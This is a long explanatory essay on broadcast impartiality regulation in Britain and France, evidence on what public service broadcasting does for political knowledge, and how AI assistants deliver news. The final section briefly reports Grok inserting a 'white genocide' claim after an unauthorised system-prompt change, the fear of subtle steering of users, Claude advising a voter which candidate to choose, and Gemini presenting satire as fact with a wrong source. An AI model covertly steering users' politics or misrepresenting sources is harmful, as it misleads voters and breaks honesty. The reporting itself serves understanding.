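Chris Banatvala, who wrote the original code, calls the distinction between news and current affairs false (Mortimer, 2026, *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*). He and Stewart Purvis, another former Ofcom executive, examined a week of GB News evening programmes and found that 39 of the 42 subjects were news events of the day. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, cites this count as evidence that the distinction is absurd. But most discussion programmes take their subjects from the day's news, so the count does not show that the presenters were reading the news. It suggests, though, that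 the channel's viewers hear a good deal about current events from politicians.

This is unusual in Europe. For *Politician Presenters*, Painter (2026) surveyed regulators in 37 other countries, and only those in Iceland and Malta gave examples of serving politicians presenting such programmes on national television. Laws or codes in 34 of the countries prevented or substantially restricted the practice. GB News's chief executive, Angelos Frangopoulos, answers that the channel always includes different political perspectives.

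GB News lost the other important case, which concerned an hour-long programme in February 2024 in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, answered questions from a studio audience. Ofcom's *People's Forum* records 547 complaints and treats the programme as dealing with a major matter. Ofcom found that Sunak had a mostly uncontested platform before a general election, and it fined the channel £100,000.

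GB News said it had planned similar programmes with other party leaders, but that Labour put its participation on hold once Ofcom announced an investigation. On 4 December 2026 the High Court upheld the breach decision. The judge said that the channel should have made other arrangements and that "there was no plan B" (RadioToday, *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine*, 2026). The court also refused permission to challenge the fine (Crane, *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth*, 2026). GB News is considering an appeal.

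As GB News argued, the investigation probably did make a second programme, with Labour, harder to arrange. But the channel chose to broadcast one side before it had secured the other. The larger problem is that the judgment came almost three years after the programme and more than two years after the election, too late to help viewers who had watched Sunak before voting.

Ofcom also faces pressure to be stricter. In November 2026 a court allowed a campaign group to challenge Ofcom's refusal to investigate TalkTV over programmes about transgender people, partly on impartiality grounds, according to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026). The government has said it is considering its options.

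### Counting minutes in France

The French regulator, Arcom, uses a more mechanical method. Channels log how long politicians speak and send Arcom the totals. Outside election periods, about a third of this time should go to the president and government. The rest goes to the parties in proportion to their standing, which Arcom judges from election results, seats, polls and their part in public debate. Arcom looks at totals over months, so a single programme can be one-sided.

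The count tightens in stages before a presidential election:

1. In the early months of the election year, candidates and their supporters get time in fair proportion to their standing.
2. Once the official list of candidates is out, the proportions still apply, and candidates must also appear at comparable times of day.
3. In roughly the last two weeks before the first round, every candidate gets the same amount of time.

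In 2022 there were twelve candidates, so each was due a twelfth of the time in the final stage. This period of equal time used to begin several weeks earlier, but Parliament shortened it in 2016 after broadcasters complained that it made them cut campaign coverage. The American equal-time rule similarly discourages stations from interviewing candidates.

The ordinary count of speaking time can leave things out. Suppose, for example, that a channel devotes a two-hour discussion to immigration and that the left-wing and right-wing parties have equal standing.

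| Speaker | Minutes | Counted as politicians' time? |
|---|---|---|
| Government minister | 10 | Yes |
| Left-wing MP | 10 | Yes |
| Right-wing MP | 10 | Yes |
| Presenter who takes no side | 20 | No |
| Columnists who agree with the right-wing MP | 70 | No |

The politicians' count covers 30 minutes, split equally between the government and the two parties. But the right-wing MP's position gets two thirds of the 120 minutes, while the left-wing MP's gets about 8 percent.

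Counting everyone would reveal that imbalance, but not the tone of the programme. The left-wing MP would be credited with ten minutes even if they were all spent answering hostile questions. The count wouldn't show that the channel had chosen immigration as its topic every night for a month. During presidential campaigns, Arcom also counts reports about a candidate unless they are explicitly hostile, but this accounts for tone only crudely.

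Speaking-time counts depend on who is defined as a politician. The journalist Éric Zemmour appeared regularly on CNews as a commentator, and his speaking time did not count as a politician's. In September 2021, when he seemed likely to run for president, Arcom's predecessor told broadcasters to start counting it, and he left his programme within days.

### The CNews decision

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, asked Arcom to act against CNews for a lack of pluralism. Arcom refused in April 2022, and the group went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. On 13 February 2024 the court ruled that Arcom had to consider the views of everyone on air, including presenters, columnists and guests (Conseil d'État, *Pluralisme et indépendance de l'information*, 2024). It gave Arcom six months to reconsider.

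In July 2024 Arcom decided to consider the variety of subjects, the diversity of speakers and the range of views, not only minutes of speaking time. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Arcom also planned to write the court's interpretation into new channel licences lasting up to ten years.

A second ruling, in July 2025, explained how far the duty went. According to the Conseil d’État's *Pluralisme à la télévision et à la radio* (2025), Arcom must check for a "clear and lasting" imbalance in the output as a whole, without assigning participants to political camps. The restriction makes sense, since a state register of commentators' opinions would be alarming, but it also makes Arcom's decisions harder to check. Anyone with the logs can add up politicians' minutes, but reasonable people may disagree about whether a month of discussion is clearly imbalanced.

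Critics fear that the broader test gives the regulator too much power over editors. Electron Libre's *Conseil d'Etat, a zany decision that violates the Media Freedom Act* argues that the test violates a European requirement that measures affecting editorial independence be justified and proportionate. The high threshold in the 2025 ruling partly answers this objection, since one partisan evening would not be a breach.

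### False balance and due weight

In *Balance as Bias* (2004), the best-known study of false balance, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it, although scientists overwhelmingly held the first. No law required these newspapers to be balanced, so journalists can evidently produce false balance out of professional habit.

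Quoting one expert from each side also affects what audiences believe. In experiments that the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 2016, people saw figures showing how many experts took each side of a question. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side thought the experts were more divided, even though they had seen the same figures.

In 2011 the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, published a review of the broadcaster's science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. He thought most of the coverage was good, but he criticised an over-rigid idea of impartiality that gave too much attention to marginal opinions, including on climate change. In 2017 a BBC radio programme let Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor, claim without challenge that average world temperatures had slightly fallen over the previous decade. Ofcom found that the programme had broken the accuracy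 rule. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they did not need to include climate change deniers to achieve balance.

Due weight is meant to prevent such mistakes. Ofcom says that broadcasters need not always present a view that contradicts established fact, and it cites the basic science of human-caused warming as an example of a broadly settled issue. A programme can therefore report the science as fact and still air several views about carbon taxes.

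One weakness of the test is that Ofcom's factors include whether established political parties challenge the science. If a large party started to deny the science, a broadcaster would have more reason to treat it as controversial, even if the evidence had not changed.

Calling an issue settled can also, perversely, leave broadcasters free to dispute it. In 2007 Channel 4 broadcast *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a documentary that denied human-caused warming. Ofcom decided that the scientific parts did not have to be impartial, because the science was no longer a matter of political controversy. It found a breach of impartiality only in the last part, on policy towards developing countries. The accuracy rule covered only news, so neither rule applied to the documentary's main claim.

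### Do the rules reduce slant?

Ofcom applies the British code to individual programmes. In 2017 it found that an edition of *Hannity*, a Fox News show then available in Britain, had broken the rule on major matters, although the same broadcast was legal in the United States.

It is harder to establish whether such rules make a country's news less slanted. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared American towns where cable carried Fox by 2000 with towns where it did not, and estimated that Fox raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. So a channel outside any impartiality code can move votes, but the study did not test what Fox would have broadcast under one. Britain also differs from the United States in its dominant BBC, its ban on political advertising on television and its party system, any of which could keep its television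 news less partisan.

Britain's newspapers are a better comparison, because they cover the same politics for the same public. They have no duty of impartiality, and many openly support a party, which British broadcasters traditionally did not do. This difference suggests that the code matters, although broadcasters' professional traditions may also contribute to it.

GB News shows that the code's wording is not enough to ensure impartiality. Rusbridger (2026) recruited 20 journalists to watch 15 hours of the channel's peak programmes, and he believes the results support his title, *GB News seems to have become Reform TV*. He is a prominent critic of the channel, and 15 hours is a small sample. Still, according to Barnett, even Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that critics were welcome to start a left-wing version of GB News.

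In *Hosting Media Bias* (2022), Julia Cagé and colleagues found that far-right guests' share of speaking time rose on Bolloré's French channels after he took control. The official count of speaking time was in force throughout but did not prevent the shift.

There is even less evidence that the codes keep audiences politically mixed. Advanced Television's *UK broadcasters warned on due impartiality* reported that participants in 29 focus groups commissioned by Ofcom strongly valued due impartiality, but their views don't show what they watch.

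The codes may be more useful for audiences that are not politically mixed. Cheshire's remark implies that a left-wing channel could balance a right-wing one, but that would do little for viewers who watch only one of them. The Russian state channel RT made an argument like Cheshire's when it appealed against an Ofcom fine. According to the law firm Wiggin, RT said its viewers already knew what everyone else thought and came to it for the Russian perspective. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal. Under the British rules, a broadcaster cannot rely on its competitors to present the other side of a major dispute.

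## Public service broadcasting: mandate, money and effect on knowledge

An impartiality code governs how a channel treats a dispute, but it does not fund reporting, and a channel that shows only films can comply with it. Public service broadcasters exist to make sure that someone produces the news. *Auntie Knows Best?* (Soroka, Andrew and colleagues, 2012) sets out the usual argument for them, which is that commercial channels need audiences and advertisers, so they make plenty of popular programmes but too little hard news (politics, public policy and international affairs). This reporting is expensive, particularly from abroad, and most advertisers have little interest in it.

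Researchers have tested the effect of public broadcasting on knowledge much more thoroughly than they have tested the fairness doctrine or equal time. Most of the evidence favours public broadcasters, provided that governments do not interfere in their newsrooms.

### How the mechanism works

A charter or statute sets out a public service broadcaster's remit. The BBC's charter requires it to serve all audiences and to inform, educate and entertain them. Entertainment can help inform people, since it draws in viewers who may then pick up some news. A remit often also covers people whom advertisers have little reason to pursue, such as speakers of minority languages.

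A broadcaster can serve everyone only if everyone can receive its signal. The aerial signal for Britain's main public service channels covers 98.5 percent of households. A subscription channel could also finance high-quality news programmes, but most of its subscribers would probably be people who already followed the news.

Countries fund public broadcasters through a licence fee on households that use television, a levy on nearly every household, a tax, or a grant from the state budget. A flat fee takes the same amount from a poor household as from a rich one. A grant avoids this, but a government that dislikes a report can cut the grant in the next budget. Finland tries to avoid both problems with a separate tax that rises with income up to a cap.

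Politicians have to decide the remit and the total budget, since the money is public. Under arm's-length governance, their involvement stops there. A board or council appoints the broadcaster's director and answers for the service as a whole, while editors choose the stories. How well this works depends heavily on who appoints the board.

Finally, a prominence rule makes public service channels easy to find. Ofcom's code for on-screen programme guides gives the first five positions to Britain's main public service channels. These include ITV and Channel 4, which are funded mainly by advertising but also have public service duties. ITV's place near the top of the guide is part of what it gets in return for producing news.

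Programme guides matter less once people choose programmes from a smart television's menu, where the manufacturer can sell the best positions to streaming companies. Britain's Media Act of 2024 therefore extended the prominence rule to those menus, covering BBC iPlayer and other designated services. German law has had a similar rule since 2020. Prominence saves a mildly interested viewer from having to search, but it has no effect on someone who sees the news and scrolls past it.

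### Britain, Germany and the United States

The same parts look quite different from one country to another.

| | BBC | ARD and ZDF (Germany) | US public stations, until 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main income | Licence fee, £174.50 a year per household in 2025 | Household levy, €18.36 a month | Donations, sponsors, states and universities, plus about $535 million a year from Congress |
| Who sets the public contribution | Ministers | The 16 state parliaments, on the advice of an independent commission | Congress |
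| Who oversees the service | A board whose chair and four other members the government selects | Councils of civic groups, parties and officials | Local owners; the president nominated the board that distributed federal money |
| Help in reaching viewers | First positions in programme guides, and a rule for smart television menus | A rule for smart television menus | Cable systems must carry local public stations |

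Germany has gone furthest in protecting its broadcasters from politicians, and its courts have enforced that protection. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and state officials could fill no more than a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. In 2021 it ordered an 86-cent increase in the monthly levy that the state of Saxony-Anhalt had blocked. The states then failed to approve the next increase, due in January 2025, and the broadcasters went back to court.

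The BBC depends more on the government of the day. Ministers froze the licence fee at £159 for two years from 2022, while prices rose quickly. The BBC's charter expires at the end of 2027, and the government began its current review with a public consultation in December 2025. It asked whether the BBC should earn more from advertising or subscriptions, and considered a charter without an expiry date. An expiring charter gives Parliament and the public a regular chance to reconsider the service, but it also means the BBC must report on ministers who are deciding its future.

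The United States created its system late and gave it little money. In 1967 Congress set up the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private non-profit body that passed federal money to stations so that officials would not choose the programmes. Most of the money went to local stations, which bought programmes from the television network PBS and the radio network NPR. The federal contribution was about $1.60 per resident a year.

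Congress usually approved this money two years ahead so that stations would not have to worry about the next budget. In July 2025, after President Trump had accused PBS and NPR of bias, Congress cancelled roughly $1.1 billion it had already approved. The corporation closed in early 2026. Layoffs and cuts in output followed at PBS, NPR and especially local stations, according to the Reuters Institute's *Do people think public service news is good for their country?* (2026). Advance approval had protected stations from gradual yearly cuts, but it could not stop a later Congress from taking the money back.

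### When a government takes over the newsroom

Public funding creates broadcasters that a government can capture. In Hungary, after Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, parliament filled the media regulator's council with the party's nominees. The council's president chose the head of the fund that controlled the public broadcasters' staff and budgets, and the broadcasters' news came to promote the government. Public broadcasting kept its legal remit and public money but was no longer governed at arm's length from the government.

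Poland's Law and Justice party took control of public broadcasting faster, through a law of January 2016 that let the treasury minister appoint and dismiss the heads of public television and radio. Public television supported the party until it lost power in 2023. The next government removed the managers within days of taking office and put the company into liquidation, which critics called unlawful. Removing the managers was another political intervention, but leaving them in place would have preserved the old government's control.

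The Reuters Institute describes similar pressure elsewhere. Slovakia's government abolished the public broadcaster and replaced it with one whose rules, critics say, increase political control. In Italy, many people saw leadership changes and editorial interventions at Rai, the public broadcaster, as a similar increase in political control. In Serbia, protesters accused the public broadcaster of favouring the government.

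The European Union's main response is the Media Freedom Act, which it adopted in 2024. Most of the act took effect in August 2025. It requires member states to protect the editorial independence of public service media, appoint their heads through open procedures, and fund them adequately and predictably. But each state still defines the remit, decides the amount of funding and designs the governing bodies. A government that wants to control its broadcaster would therefore be responsible for carrying out the act, and the EU can do little to stop it quickly.

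### Do viewers learn, or do informed people watch?

In most rich democracies, people who watch public service news know more about politics than people who don't. This is only weak evidence that the broadcasts inform them, because people who already know and care about politics are more likely to choose a serious newscast. If BBC viewers answer seven questions out of ten correctly and other people answer five, the BBC may have taught its viewers the two extra answers, or they may have known them already. The main studies deal with this selection problem in different ways.

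Comparing whole countries avoids the problem of viewers sorting themselves between channels, because hardly anyone chooses a country for its television news. *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (Curran, Iyengar and colleagues, 2009) compared what the news reported and what the public knew in four countries. Denmark and Finland had public service systems, Britain had a mixture of public and commercial television, and the United States had a commercial system. The study found that public service television gave more attention to public affairs and international news than the American model, and fostered more knowledge of both. Much the same team extended the work in *Cross-National versus Individual-Level Differences in Political Information* (Iyengar, Curran and colleagues, 2010).

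But Denmark and the United States differ in much more than television. Schools, inequality and the size of a country could all affect how much people know, and an American can more easily ignore foreign news than a Dane can. Curran and colleagues themselves concluded that wider social processes matter more than the way a country organises its media.

Comparing people who don't care about politics is more revealing. Soroka and colleagues cite research by Toril Aalberg and James Curran, which found that such people were still fairly well informed in European countries with strong public broadcasters but knew very little in the United States. By-product learning would produce this pattern, though better schools might too.

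**Matching similar viewers.** Soroka and colleagues looked inside six countries instead, using online surveys from 2010. They first estimated how likely each person was to watch public television news, given their age, education, interest in the news and use of newspapers and radio. They then compared people who watched it at least five days a week with people who were about as likely to do so but watched less:

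*effect = average of (a regular viewer's score − the average score of that viewer's matches)*

The researchers did the same for commercial news. The scores came from 10 to 16 questions on recent news, such as what the Copenhagen summit was about and why Tiger Woods had stopped playing golf. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary within a country. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would lift someone in Norway from the middle to about the 68th percentile.

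| Country | Effect of public news | Effect of commercial news | Public advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.31 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| Norway | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Japan | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Canada | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| South Korea | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Italy | −0.11 | 0.14 | −0.25 |

(The last column shows the differences between the unrounded figures.) The effect of public news was statistically clear in Britain, Norway, Japan and Canada, though the Canadian effect disappeared when the researchers used ordinary regression instead of matching. The Korean and Italian estimates were too small or imprecise to distinguish from zero.

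Soroka and colleagues then compared the size of the public advantage with three features of each broadcaster. The advantage was largest where the law gave the broadcaster the most independence from government, as in Britain and Norway, and smallest in Italy, where the law gave it the least. The advantage also tended to be larger where more of the broadcaster's income was public and where its audience share was higher, although South Korea's public broadcaster had about a quarter of all viewing and no advantage. With only six countries, none of these patterns can be tested statistically, and countries with independent broadcasters may have other good institutions that explain the advantage.

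Matching also controls only for the characteristics that researchers measure. Two people may report the same interest in the news while one follows it much more closely. The British results suggest that such differences remained. Regular viewers of ITV's news scored well below their matches, even on soft news such as sport and celebrities, and ITV's news is unlikely to have made them less knowledgeable. Watching less BBC news does not seem to explain the gap either, because it remained in a regression that controlled for BBC viewing. Some of the large knowledge advantage linked to public broadcasting in Britain is therefore probably due to differences in who chooses to watch it.

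Strömbäck (2016), in *Does Public Service TV and the Intensity of the Political Information Environment Matter?*, accounted for prior knowledge by surveying the same Swedes four times between April and September 2014, a period that included a European and a national election. The first survey asked ten general questions about the political system. Each later survey asked six questions about events since the previous one, so nobody could have known the answers in advance. Respondents had 20 seconds for each question, which left little time to search the web.

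The study compared Sweden's two main public newscasts, *Rapport* and *Aktuellt*, with the newscast on the commercial channel TV4. It controlled for general political knowledge, interest, education, age and gender, and for watching the other newscasts. In each of the three later surveys, people who watched *Rapport* daily gave about half a correct answer more, out of six, than people who never watched it. *Aktuellt* had a clear positive effect in only one of these surveys. TV4's newscast had a slightly negative effect in all three, which was statistically significant in two.

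A gain of half an answer is modest, though regular viewers could make the same gain every few weeks. Political interest mattered more. The two public newscasts came from the same broadcaster, with the same funding and legal independence, so a programme's design must matter as well as its ownership. Strömbäck's data could not explain the difference between the two programmes.

His design is the best of these at ruling out what people already knew as the explanation, but it doesn't remove selection completely. A person who became absorbed in the 2014 campaign might have watched more *Rapport* and also read more newspapers. Only a third of the people he invited completed all four surveys, and they may have been unusually interested in politics. He found that television news had about the same effect during the national campaign as in the quiet summer months, which suggests that people can learn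 from a regular newscast outside elections too.

### Knowledge and false beliefs in 18 countries

*News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries* (Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues, 2026) measured both political knowledge and false beliefs, because a person can know who runs the health ministry and still believe something false about vaccines. The researchers surveyed 26,000 people in Israel, the United States and 16 European countries, including Britain, in May and June 2022. They tested political knowledge with four questions, and only 35 percent of respondents could pick out the UN secretary-general from four names. To measure false beliefs, they asked how certain people were that statements about climate change and Covid-19 were true, and used the four statements that worked best across countries.

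The heaviest users of public service news scored 64 percent higher on knowledge than the lightest users, and almost 50 percent lower on false beliefs. Heavy users of commercial television news scored 39 percent lower on knowledge and 28 percent higher on false beliefs. These percentages come from a statistical scale, not a count of correct answers. In the study's Austrian results, for example, heavy users of commercial news scored 158 percent lower on knowledge, which would be impossible if the scale counted correct answers. The percentages are useful for comparing kinds of news, but are little help in judging how much anyone learned.

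The link between public news and knowledge was about four times as strong in the countries with more press freedom as in those with less. Poland was the clearest exception to the general pattern. Law and Justice still controlled Polish public television at the time, and its heavy users held 69 percent more false beliefs than people who avoided it. Heavy users of Polish commercial news held 30 percent fewer. Polish viewers of public news also seemed to know less about politics, but that result was not statistically significant.

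Public news was more strongly linked to knowledge among people with less education, while upmarket newspapers had a stronger link among the highly educated. If viewers do learn from it, public television narrows the knowledge gap between the two groups, which is close to the aim of its remit to inform everyone. Public news was also linked to fewer false beliefs at every level of education, but most strongly among the highly educated.

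All of this comes from a single survey, and Van Aelst and colleagues do not claim that public news caused the differences. Someone who rejects the scientific consensus on vaccines may well avoid a broadcaster that reports it. The survey shows how widespread the pattern is and where it does not hold, while the Swedish panel is better evidence that viewers learn.

Both studies may also understate what a public broadcaster does for a country. Van Aelst and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that strong public broadcasters also raise the standard of commercial news, presumably because rivals have to compete with them. In that case, people who never watch the public channel still benefit from it, and comparing public and commercial audiences misses that benefit.

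### What happened when public television arrived

Gentzkow compared places that got television early with places that got it late, which also avoids the selection problem because viewers could not choose when a signal reached them. Most European governments introduced television as a public service. *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2017) explains that using the same method there can therefore test whether American turnout fell because of television itself or because of what American stations broadcast.

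Norway's state broadcaster, NRK, extended television across the country in the 1960s and 1970s. Mountains and distance largely determined when each municipality got a signal. In *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016), Rune Sørensen compared the dates television arrived with turnout over four decades and followed individual voters through three election studies. He found that public television became an important source of political information and modestly increased turnout.

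Cable television had the opposite effect after Norway liberalised broadcasting in 1981. Ellingsen and Hernæs (2018), in *The impact of commercial television on turnout and public policy*, found that turnout in municipal elections fell where more homes had cable. People there also encountered less political information in the media. This contrast within one country is better evidence than a comparison between Norway and the United States. But cable increased the number of channels as well as introducing commercial ones, so part of its effect may have come from viewers using the extra choice to avoid the news, as Prior observed among Americans.

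In Canada, public television lowered turnout. Until 1958 the government allowed only one station in each local market, either public or private. Both carried the public broadcaster's national programmes, but private stations added local news, according to Brock University's *Economics Professor Andrew Dickens Examines How Local TV News Shapes Political Engagement* (2026). Dickens and his co-author, Mathias Bühler, could therefore compare districts with much the same national television but different amounts of local news. They used expected signal strength to separate the effect of television from the reasons some places got it first.

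In *National Content, Local Consequences*, 190researchblog reports that turnout fell by 2.1 percentage points in districts with public television, compared with districts that had no television, and did not measurably change in districts with private stations. Members of Parliament from districts with public television also spoke less about local matters and voted more often with their parties, and incumbents' electoral advantage grew by roughly 11 percent. Bühler and Dickens conclude that voters who heard less about their own representatives found it harder to judge them.

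Voting systems may explain the difference between Norway and Canada. Norwegians choose between party lists, so national news gives them much of the information they need. Canadians elect a single member for each district, and national news includes little about most of those members. Gentzkow gave a similar reason for television's effect on American congressional elections.

Canada's public broadcaster was meant to build a shared national outlook, and it may have done so. But a service can give everyone the same national news and still leave them ignorant of the candidates on their own ballot. This makes the American cuts of 2025 more worrying than they might seem given how little the federal government spent on public broadcasting, because local stations suffered most.

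### Critics, competitors and absent viewers

Public broadcasters also need enough political support to keep their funding, and that support is uneven. The Reuters Institute asked people in 26 countries whether public service news had a good or bad effect on life in their country. On average, 37 percent said good, 22 percent said bad and 35 percent took a mixed view. The positive share minus the negative share was +48 percentage points in Norway, close to zero in Britain and −23 in Serbia.

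People on the left were usually more positive than people on the right. In Britain the balance was +18 points on the left and −36 on the right, and the gap was widest in the United States. But in Italy the left was much more negative than the right, which suggests that people judge a public broadcaster partly by who they think controls it. Among respondents with a negative view, 71 percent objected to influence by politicians or other interests. Sweden, Australia and the United States were the only countries where a majority of respondents with a positive view believed that the news was free from political and commercial influence.

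These answers do not show whether a broadcaster is biased or whether its audience learns anything. But a service that half the country distrusts will have trouble providing facts that everyone accepts, however accurate its reporting. In Britain, 39 percent of people who used BBC news thought public service news had a good effect, compared with 14 percent of those who didn't. Some of the second group had presumably stopped watching because they disliked it. An impartiality code such as Ofcom's may help limit the damage, but the British figures show that it does not prevent the split.

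**Crowding out private news.** Newspaper publishers have long complained that free public news makes it harder for them to sell subscriptions. The complaint is reasonable in principle, since a reader who gets a good free article has less reason to pay for a similar one. Finnish publishers complained to the European Commission about the public broadcaster's written news, and in 2022 Finland's parliament required most of it to accompany video or audio.

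But the survey gives publishers little support. People who thought public service news had a good effect were twice as likely to pay for online news as people who thought its effect was bad. This is partly because people who value news tend to like and buy more of it, so the figure cannot show how many would subscribe if the public service closed. Few respondents who criticised public service news worried about its effect on competitors.

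Soroka and colleagues doubt, mainly because of the cost, that commercial television would produce more hard news if it no longer had a public rival. They point out that *World News*, one of the main American commercial newscasts, carried less than two minutes of international affairs a day. American commercial channels have had only a small public competitor, so it is unclear why commercial channels would do better in a country that closed a large public broadcaster.

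The most serious threat to public broadcasting may be that people stop watching. In 2014, half of Swedes watched one of the two public newscasts at least five days a week, and Strömbäck's results depend on that kind of habit. Ofcom found that 48 percent of British people aged 16 to 24 watched any broadcast television in an average week in 2023, down from 76 percent in 2018. Public broadcasters now publish on social media to reach younger people. But Van Aelst and colleagues found that people who relied on social media for news generally knew less about politics, and that people who relied on messaging services knew less still and held many more false beliefs.

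A public broadcaster that publishes on YouTube also gives up much of its control over who sees its news, because YouTube's recommendations determine which videos appear first. Rules about programme guides and television menus don't apply to those recommendations. In July 2025 Ofcom recommended that public service programmes be easy to find on YouTube, on fair commercial terms, and said the government might need to legislate.

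## How AI assistants deliver news and political information

An AI assistant writes its own text, which can include claims that none of its sources published, whereas a broadcaster whose news appears on YouTube still makes the videos.

### How an assistant composes a political answer

During the 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles, a voter named Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, asked Anthropic's assistant Claude for help with her ballot. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. She especially wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, who briefly looked likely to reach the general election. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman.

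The model behind an AI assistant first learns language and many facts from a fixed body of text. The developer then trains it further to give the kind of answers the developer wants, which affects the model's tone, what it refuses to discuss and sometimes its political leaning. Anthropic explains that because the text is fixed, Claude does not automatically know about new candidates or election results.

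The developer also adds written instructions, called a system prompt, to each conversation, and users normally don't see them. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could steer millions of users in the same way, but more subtly.

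The assistant can search the web for recent events. It writes the search terms, reads some of the results and bases its answer on them. But it doesn't always search, and an answer from training alone may describe an election race as it stood months earlier. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, Anthropic used more than 600 prompts about candidates, voting procedures and key races to check whether Claude searched when it should.

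The user supplies the rest through the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and any saved history or profile. Taylor asked for progressive groups and got them. A voter who asked for conservative groups would presumably have received different links and perhaps different advice.

Some developers add a separate filter that can block an answer. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) describes signs of such a filter in Microsoft's Copilot. From May 2024, Copilot replaced answers to some election questions with a message saying that it could not respond and suggesting a web search.

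The user usually sees a few paragraphs, perhaps with links. They can't see the assistant's instructions or the pages it found and ignored, and often can't tell whether a sentence came from a news site or from training. Following the links would help, but many people don't. In a survey of 27 countries, 9 percent of people used chatbots for news and only 4 percent said they always or often clicked through to the original source, according to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

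### How this differs from a broadcast

Television viewers could learn about politics by accident because stations schedule the news, but an AI assistant responds to questions, so someone who asks for a recipe gets only a recipe. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations with a chatbot they built, and abortion in 0.04 percent. Search engines are a partial exception because people see AI-written answers there without having chosen an assistant, though they still have to search for something.

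Conversations with assistants are also private, so a candidate may never find out that an assistant has described them wrongly. Fred Cook, by contrast, could ask for a reply because Hargis had attacked him on air.

Two neighbours watching the same newscast see the same thing, but if they ask an AI assistant the same thing, they may get different answers. The answers can vary because of the wording of the question, the user's history or chance variation in the text the system produces. As a result, no single recording captures the answers an assistant gave the public on a given night.

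Control over AI assistants is unusually concentrated. The three American networks reached huge audiences, but each made its own editorial decisions, and so did local stations. A developer's change to a model's training or instructions can affect every conversation that uses that model, in every country and language.

### How many people ask about news and politics

ChatGPT had more than 200 million weekly users in August 2024. In six countries that the Reuters Institute surveys every year, weekly use of AI assistants rose from 18 percent of people in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025. It reached 51 percent in 2026, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026).

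Far fewer people use them for news. The institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which covers 48 markets, found that 10 percent used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and only 1 percent called AI their main source. The growth came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reported no growth in Britain or the United States. Weekly use was 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest.

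Ofcom's figures for Britain look higher, partly because they cover a month instead of a week. Zhang (2026) reports in *英调查：约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻* that 21 percent of adults had got news through AI in the past month, including 13 percent through ChatGPT.

Among the most intensive news consumers, 18 percent used chatbots for news, compared with 7 percent of people who follow the news once a day. So far, assistants mainly give more information to people who already had plenty, not to the people whom by-product learning used to reach. But the survey question may miss some political use, since a person who asks how a tariff works might not call that news. In Simon's survey, 38 percent had used AI in the past week to get information of any kind.

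Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) provides some of the few published figures on what people ask AI assistants. In a sample of 250,000 American conversations from late September, 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent, or roughly 25 conversations. These shares depend heavily on how politics is defined. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses a different classification, puts politics at only about half a percent of American conversations and found that 3 percent of those political conversations ended in advice.

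Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that conversations about politics rose to about 10 percent of the total on Election Day, and that more than 5 percent were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help weigh the options or to decide for them.

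If Gentzkow and the Canadian researchers are right about local candidates, national television was least useful in contests such as judicial elections. An assistant that can find and explain a judge's record could fill that gap. But these races also have the fewest published sources, and a voter who knows nothing about the candidates will struggle to notice a mistake.

All these figures come from one company's data on its own users. Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's, and the percentages do not show how anyone voted.

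### How accurate the answers are

The largest test of how AI assistants answer news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists marked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any opinions the assistant had added to what its sources said.

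Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, usually because the cited page did not support the claim or the answer gave no source. Twenty percent had significant accuracy problems, and 14 percent lacked important context. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with an average of about a third for the other three assistants.

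One of Gemini's answers combined several problems. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment, changed the words of a joke, presented it as fact and linked to a different publisher's video.

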